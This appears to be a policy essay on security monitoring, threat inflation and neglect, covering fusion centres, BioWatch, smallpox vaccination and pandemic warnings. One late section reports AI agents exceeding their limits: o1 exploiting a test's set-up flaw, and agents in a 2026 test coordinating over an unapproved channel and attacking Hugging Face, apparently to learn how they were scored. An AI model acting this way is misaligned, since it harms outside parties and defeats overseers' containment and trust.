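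The subcommittee "could identify nothing that uncovered a terrorist threat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). Former officials told the investigators that the department judged officers partly by how many reports they filed. This may help explain the reading list, since an officer who saw no terrorists for a month still had a reason to file reports. An agency watching for engineered pandemics could face the same pressure, because it might go decades without seeing one.

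Homeland Security called the subcommittee's findings out of date and inaccurate. Officials credited fusion centres with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The subcommittee's parent committee also denounced the report and praised the centres, according to Dansky (2012), in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*.

Defenders of the fusion centres reasonably objected that the sample covered only what officers sent to Washington. A centre could have helped two local police forces share a useful tip without any federal report mentioning it. The sample is better evidence about privacy, because it includes what officers chose to write down before anyone stopped them. The department also damaged its credibility. FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) reported that the department had an assessment that found serious weaknesses in the centres, but at first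 told investigators the document did not exist.

### British disinformation units in the pandemic

During the coronavirus pandemic, several British government units searched online for false claims about the virus. The Rapid Response Unit, in the Cabinet Office, and the Counter Disinformation Unit, in the department for digital policy, were civilian. The Army's 77th Brigade, which conducts information warfare, supported some of this work.

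The campaign group Big Brother Watch investigated these units using freedom-of-information requests and subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. It published the results in *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023). The files included posts by people who had lawfully criticised the government's policies, including Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, Law Gazette reported. The Conservative MP David Davis and the journalist Peter Hitchens also appeared in the files. A soldier from the 77th Brigade told the group that his unit had analysed British people's views on the government's handling of the pandemic, although senior generals had denied that troops spied on the public.

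The government answered that the Counter Disinformation Unit watches "narratives" and trends and does not monitor individuals. In its written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the government accepts that the material can include names and social media accounts, and says that data-protection law permits this. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an official who summarises opposition to lockdowns will naturally quote its best-known supporters. But the government still ends up with a file that lists a retired judge's opinions under the heading of disinformation.

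The evidence is limited because it comes from a group that campaigns against surveillance and partly from a single anonymous soldier. It does not show that anyone on file lost a job or faced prosecution. Big Brother Watch later reported that the number of posts the government flagged to social media companies had fallen by 95% since its investigation, but the pandemic had also faded by then.

Responsibility for oversight was unclear. In December 2022 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, complained that the government refused to let it examine the Counter Disinformation Unit, now the National Security Online Information Team. The unit was doing something close to intelligence work, but it was outside the committee's remit because it was part of a civilian department. This also meant that ordinary information laws applied to it, which made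 the investigation possible. Those laws also cover the Army, and the group used them to obtain military files. A similar unit inside GCHQ could have ignored the freedom-of-information requests.

### What people stopped reading

Surveillance may affect people even if no official ever looks at their data. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested whether people avoided sensitive subjects after newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the NSA in June 2013. His 2016 paper *Chilling Effects* examined monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

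Penney compared the level and trend of views before and after June 2013. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of other Wikipedia articles did not show the same sudden drop. This supports his explanation that some readers feared attracting the government's attention.

Penney's study has several weaknesses. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 led many people to read articles on terrorism, so views would probably have fallen that summer anyway. The page counts also left out views on mobile phones, which more people were starting to use, though this should have affected the comparison articles too. Penney could not tell which readers were American or ask why they stayed away. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the same disclosures, so Penney was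 probably right that the disclosures had some effect, even if his estimate is too high.

Readers were reacting to news of a huge secret programme, and a small, openly described monitor might not frighten anyone. But a monitor depends on people reporting what they know, and a biology student who is afraid to search for "anthrax" may also be afraid to report that a classmate has been trying to buy it.

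### Whether the law can restrain a security agency

Defenders of embedding can argue that democracies have had decades to develop controls for security agencies, and that many civilian offices have nothing comparable. In Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve the most intrusive warrants, and independent inspectors check what the agencies do with the material. These controls worked, but slowly, when MI5, the domestic security service, mishandled people's data. In 2019 it emerged that the inspectors had found serious failings in how MI5 stored the data, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held some of it unlawfully for years.

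Secret courts can also impose useful limits. The American surveillance court sometimes appoints an outside lawyer to argue against the government. According to an article in The Volokh Conspiracy, one such lawyer warned the court that vetting people who want to enter the United States could expose the identities of Americans they knew. The court then restricted when the NSA could pass on those identities. The article says the limits may go too far, so they evidently had some effect.

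Time limits are less reliable. Section 702 was due to lapse on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not agreed to renew it. But the court had approved another year of collection in March, and companies that refused to hand over messages still risked fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). A legislature that wants a monitor's powers to end on a certain date has to end existing authorisations then too.

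Civilian agencies also misuse personal data, or let others do so. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, only to fight the coronavirus. In January 2021, a minister admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case.

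After a public outcry, Singapore's parliament limited police access to contact-tracing data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. Most residents had joined the scheme by then. Moving the data from a security agency to a health ministry would not have prevented police access, because the police could have asked the ministry for the data. A law that restricts monitoring data to one purpose has to bind every agency that might want the data and be in force before collection starts.

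## How weakly evidenced threats are exaggerated or missed

How much money, secrecy or personal data a monitoring agency can reasonably ask for depends partly on the strength of the evidence for the danger. Officials can make claims that go beyond that evidence, which is called threat inflation, or neglect a danger until it does serious harm. The past 25 years do not fit very well with the pattern critics tend to expect, in which security agencies exaggerate dangers and civilian agencies neglect them.

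### Four grades of evidence

| Evidence | Example | What it usually justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Never observed | An AI system that permanently escapes human control | Research and a watch for early signs |
| Shown in a laboratory | Bird flu that spreads through the air between ferrets | Limits on the work itself and cheap preparations |
| Seen in isolated incidents | The anthrax letters of 2001 | Reporting duties, stockpiles and rehearsals |
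| Recurring | Influenza pandemics | Permanent monitoring with its own budget |

The last column is only a rule of thumb. The grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so a threat that has never occurred may still deserve more attention than one that occurs every year.

Officials often obscure how well evidenced a threat is by describing it too broadly. The anthrax letters of 2001 were a bioterrorist attack that infected 22 people. Nobody has killed a hundred thousand people by spraying germs over a city, so the evidence that this could happen comes from models and weapons research. A minister who hears that "bioterrorism has already happened" may think the larger attack is much better evidenced than it is.

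### How officials come to exaggerate

An agency that identifies a new danger can ask for money to fight it, and so can its suppliers. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, recalls that after 2001 the national laboratories, best known for their nuclear work, offered the new Department of Homeland Security many novel but immature projects. This can distort policy even if nobody lies, because people who spend their careers on one danger may sincerely rate it above the dangers other people study.

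Secrecy makes exaggeration harder to correct. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a shorter public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version omitted many of the analysts' caveats and the names of the agencies that disagreed. Most legislators and voters therefore saw a more confident case than the analysts had written. The invasion forces found no stockpiles of the weapons described in the estimate.

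Preparing for the worst case is usually sensible, but it can also cause confusion. In July 2009 Britain's health department, a civilian body, published planning figures for swine flu of up to 65,000 deaths. Newspapers repeated the top figure as if it were a forecast, but fewer than 500 people died.

Officials also usually face more blame for missing a threat than for monitoring one needlessly. An official who closes a monitoring programme before an attack will be named in an inquiry, while one who keeps a useless programme running is likely to face a critical audit at worst. But officials can also suffer for overreacting. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness. The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

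### Acting on a one per cent chance

In November 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

The idea behind this is reasonable. A 1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, so a government should be willing to do a lot to reduce that chance. Sending investigators to question the scientists would be worthwhile even if the chance were far below 1%.

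Treating a small risk as certain becomes a problem when the response carries its own small chance of disaster. Suppose a military strike would halve a 1% risk of a bomb killing a million people, saving 5,000 lives on average, but has a one-in-200 chance of starting a war that kills a million. The war risk would kill 5,000 people on average, so the strike saves no lives on balance. If officials treat the bomb as certain, they will credit the strike with saving 500,000 lives. To be consistent, they would also have to treat the war as certain, and then the rule gives them no guidance.

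The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. An independent scientific review found the evidence consistent with his guilt but not conclusive, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *25 Years After Amerithrax*. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in an American programme to protect people from anthrax. The government responded to the attack by giving many more people access to anthrax.

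### The BioWatch air sensors

BioWatch is a network of air samplers meant to warn American cities of a biological attack. President Bush announced it in January 2003, and Homeland Security had the first samplers in place within 80 days. The department moved this quickly by adapting equipment from other air-monitoring work without testing it sufficiently for its new use, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

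Each sampler draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A technician takes the filter to a public health laboratory, which tests it for DNA from a handful of dangerous germs. If the first test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other stretches of the same germ's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares an alarm, and a committee of local health officials and emergency services decides what to do. The alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the germs reach the filter. That could still be days before the first patients fall ill, and antibiotics work best when people take them before symptoms start.

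Between 2003 and 2014 BioWatch raised 149 alarms, and GAO found that none came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a serious infection. These relatives live naturally in the environment, and until BioWatch began, scientists had no reason to find out how common they were. *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that Homeland Security officials denied that the alarms were false positives, arguing that the system had detected something. It had, but a mayor deciding whether to close the subway would have needed to know whether there had been an attack.

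The department changed the tests in 2011 and 2012 and had no alarms in the following two years. The auditors did not establish whether the changes were the reason. One of the changes was a stricter cut-off for a positive result, which generally also makes a test more likely to miss a real germ.

It is unclear whether BioWatch would detect a biological attack. The Department of Homeland Security said the system could detect any attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but had never specified how sensitive the equipment had to be to do that. The department's computer models of attacks did not use the results of its equipment tests. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because nobody can test the system by releasing live anthrax in a city.

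The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported from a draft audit that BioWatch had cost about $1 billion by 2012, and that the Department of Homeland Security wanted automatic sensors estimated to cost $3.1 billion over their first five years. The department cancelled those sensors in 2014. GAO's *Biodefense* describes a later replacement, BD21, which was meant to detect unusual particles in the air more quickly. Its sensors could not tell pollen or dust from dangerous germs. In tests, the technology detected simulated viruses in only eight of 168 attempts, according to HSToday. The department then paused the project, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

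Another audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), found that the samplers covered only 22 states and tested for six of the 14 germs on the department's own list of threats. The department had not reconsidered where to put samplers since 2003. In 2018 and 2019 more than 900 samples went uncollected, nearly all because a sampler had lost power, sometimes because somebody had unplugged it. Testing for fewer than half the listed germs is a much bigger gap than the missed samples or the limited coverage of states. With about 600 samplers, 900 missed samples would be well under 1% of the total, and a sampler in a sparsely populated area, such as much of Wyoming, would be poor value.

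BioWatch is still running, now under FEMA. Congress agreed in its 2026 spending law to dismantle the office that had managed it, according to Legis1. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) lists more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas, still in 22 states, and offers $35 million in grants, mostly for collecting the filters. The network is growing slightly. St. Charles County, near St. Louis, decided in July to add at least three samplers at federal expense. Officials in DHS's science directorate have also promised new spending on detecting biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026).

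Mauroni argues that the programme survived because nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a flawed system that might one day catch an attack. He also faults Congress, which would not pay for a better one. Both explanations are plausible, and together they would explain why the programme was kept but not improved.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better sensor would have trouble with an event as rare as a biological attack. As an invented example, suppose a city collects 30 air samples a day, or 10,950 a year, and one sample in 10,000 gives a false alarm. Suppose also that a real attack happens once in 50 years and, generously, that the sensors always detect it.

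- False alarms per year: 10,950 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.1
- Real alarms per year: 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02
- Chance that an alarm is real: 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 1.1) ≈ 0.018, or nearly 2%

Over 50 years the city would have about 55 false alarms and one real one, although the test gives a false alarm for only one sample in 10,000. Cutting that rate to one in 100,000 would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 15%. If attacks came once in 500 years, about one in 550 alarms from the original sensors would be real.

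BioWatch averaged about 12 false alarms a year up to 2014. If a real attack happened once every 50 years, the chance that any one alarm was real would have been about one in 600. But a large attack would probably set off several neighbouring samplers, so a cluster of alarms deserves far more weight than a single alarm.

An agency trained to act fast could do great damage with such a system. If it closed the subway and handed out antibiotics after every alarm, it would almost always be responding to a false one. People would have side effects from drugs they did not need, and by the twentieth alarm many would ignore the instructions. If the agency also suspected a foreign state, it might retaliate for an attack that had not taken place. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system falsely indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a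 real attack would have been bigger and reported a malfunction, although his instructions favoured passing the warning on.

The agency still needs to respond quickly, because a person who has inhaled anthrax may have only days to start treatment. It can answer every alarm with steps that do little harm, such as retesting the filter, checking nearby samplers and telephoning hospitals, and save disruptive measures for alarms that those checks don't rule out. BioWatch worked roughly like this because local health officials could decide how to respond, and by 2012 they had never ordered an evacuation after an alarm.

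### The smallpox vaccination plan

In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate Americans against smallpox, an eradicated disease that had killed about 30% of those infected. Officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might have obtained the virus. Vaccination would be mandatory for about 500,000 military personnel and voluntary for about 500,000 civilian health workers. Up to 10 million more health workers, police officers and firefighters would follow.

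Fewer than 40,000 civilians had volunteered by the end of October 2003. Many hospitals declined to take part. Health workers knew that the vaccine, which contains a live virus, could cause serious illness, and for the first few months there was no dedicated federal fund to compensate those it harmed. An Institute of Medicine committee later found that the government had never properly explained why the vaccinations were necessary. Officials could not share whatever intelligence they had, so they were asking nurses to accept a known risk to protect against a threat the nurses could not assess. The Pentagon could order vaccinations, and had vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May.

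In a 2005 paper in *JAMA*, Christine Casey and colleagues counted the harms reported among civilians who received the smallpox vaccine. They found 100 serious cases, including 85 people who went to hospital and three who died. Some may have fallen ill for other reasons, and the paper did not show that the vaccine caused the deaths. But 21 people had inflammation of the heart or its lining, more than doctors had expected from earlier experience with the vaccine. Nobody caught smallpox, and investigators found none in Iraq after the invasion.

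The smallpox vaccination plan may have been right even though no attack came. In a 2003 paper in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Samuel Bozzette and colleagues estimated that vaccinating health workers across the country would kill about 25 people. By their estimate, it would still prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of a large attack through airports was above 0.2%, or the chance of a smaller attack inside a building was above 22%. The case for vaccinating therefore depended almost entirely on which attack officials had in mind, and they never published an estimate of how likely either was.

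At the same time, the government took the safer step of buying and storing enough vaccine for every American. The vaccine usually protects people who get it within a few days of exposure, so the stockpile offered much of the benefit without making anyone ill.

### Nuclear weapons against asteroids

When the Cold War ended, American weapons laboratories lost their main opponent, and some of their scientists became interested in asteroids. At a workshop in 1992 they discussed using nuclear explosions to deflect or destroy one. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, suggested in 1995 that American and Russian designers develop a device about 20 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so the danger was real, but the scientists also had an obvious interest in finding a new use for nuclear weapons.

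The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro replied in *Nature* in 1994 that the defence could be more dangerous than the asteroids. A country that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto a collision course. There are many more asteroids to misuse than to deflect, because for every one that hits the Earth by chance, thousands of similar size pass closer than the Moon. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle the size of its orbit has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. Large impacts are so rare that even a small yearly chance of misuse could outweigh the natural danger.

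An asteroid would make a poor weapon, because it would take years to arrive, astronomers might notice its change of course, and any country able to redirect one already has missiles. Sagan and Ostro were thinking partly of leaders whom these drawbacks would not deter. They advised looking for dangerous asteroids first and not building the means to move them until somebody found one.

Governments mostly followed that order, and it worked well. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is known to be on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, without explosives. A nuclear device might still be the only option for a very large asteroid or one discovered late. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that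 the American nuclear weapons agency was keeping some old warhead parts until officials decided whether asteroid defence required them. Storing the parts costs little and keeps the option open, but it gives the agency a reason not to dismantle them.

### The pandemic warnings before 2020

Of the dangers in this section, the evidence was strongest for pandemics, with four influenza pandemics in the previous century or so. In January 2019 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, told the Senate that the United States would remain vulnerable to the next large outbreak. From January to August that year, the American health department ran an exercise that simulated the spread of a new influenza virus from China. The simulated outbreak killed 586,000 Americans, and federal agencies argued during the exercise over who was in charge. In September a panel set up by the World Health Organization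 and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

Governments did little with these warnings. The United States distributed about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and had not fully replaced them before COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans.

This counts against expecting a security agency's standing to solve the problem, because the head of American intelligence had given the warning in person and his predecessors had given similar ones for years. Thin evidence does not explain the neglect either. The warnings had no date, so a finance ministry could always put off the spending for another year. The mild 2009 pandemic had also made officials wary. European parliamentarians had accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating it, and such accusations are one way that inflating a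 threat can lead people to neglect the next one.

### AI agents that broke into a company

For years, the idea that AI systems might break into computers without anyone telling them to was mostly a forecast. Laboratory evidence came in September 2024, when OpenAI described a security test of its o1 model. The model found that the target computer had not started, then used a mistake in the test's set-up to reach a part of the system it was not supposed to use and got the answer from there. It did no harm, and the route it found was easy.

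In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated from one another. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents had probably been responsible.

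Autonomous intrusion went from a laboratory result to a documented incident in less than two years. The developer realised that its own agents had carried out the attack only after the victim announced it, so monitoring inside the company was too slow. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October cover incidents like this one.

People could also exaggerate what the attack shows. The investigators relied on records from OpenAI, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted. Most importantly, the agents did not take lasting control of anything, and OpenAI contained them. The incident is strong evidence that agents can break out of a test and attack a real company, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could permanently escape human control, which nobody has observed.

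### Guarding against both errors

Officials can **state thresholds in advance**, before fear or money affects their judgement. Asteroid scientists already do this. An international network of observatories issues a notice when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4, wide enough to devastate a city, passed that threshold for an impact in 2032. The network issued its notice and astronomers booked more telescope time, whereas Cheney's rule would have required somebody to start preparing a mission to deflect the asteroid. The chance of impact rose to about 3% in February and had fallen almost to zero by the end of the month.

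Nobody can calculate the chance of a terrorist attack precisely, but a threshold for action can be based on observable events. A city might agree to distribute antibiotics if two neighbouring samplers detect anthrax and a second laboratory confirms it. An AI developer might agree to stop a test if any agent contacts an outside computer. A fixed threshold would also have forced officials to act when they preferred to wait.

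Outside scrutiny has a mixed record. Auditors exposed BioWatch's weaknesses and told Homeland Security not to upgrade the system until it knew what the existing one could do. The department agreed, but six years later other auditors found that the department was still using a map drawn in 2003. Critics should have the right to a public answer by a set date. They should also be able to argue that a danger is being ignored, since an auditor who looks only at existing programmes won't find a missing one. Where the evidence is secret, the public answer should at least name the agencies that disagree.

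**Expiry dates** shift the burden of proof to a programme's supporters. Somebody would have to take responsibility for closing BioWatch, but if its funding expired every five years, its supporters would have to show Congress that it worked in order to renew it. However, a useful monitor could lapse after a quiet decade, even though quiet decades are normal when catastrophes are rare. It would be safer to put expiry dates on particular technologies or emergency powers and leave the duty to monitor in place.

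Finally, monitors can **publish forecasts that others can score**. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to something that happened scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, while one who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters with good records, and experts on particular risks, how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The typical forecaster gave it a 2.3% chance, and the typical expert 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated how fast AI was improving. If their forecasts had not been published, many of them might now remember having expected it.

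Scores are less useful for the catastrophes themselves. If an agency puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 1% a year and none occurs for ten years, the estimate could still be right, or a hundred times too high. The institute also found little connection between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about human extinction. But an agency can forecast the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a new model will pass a particular hacking test by June. It can do this even when the test is secret, because a forecast that some model has a 40% chance of passing reveals very little about the test's contents.
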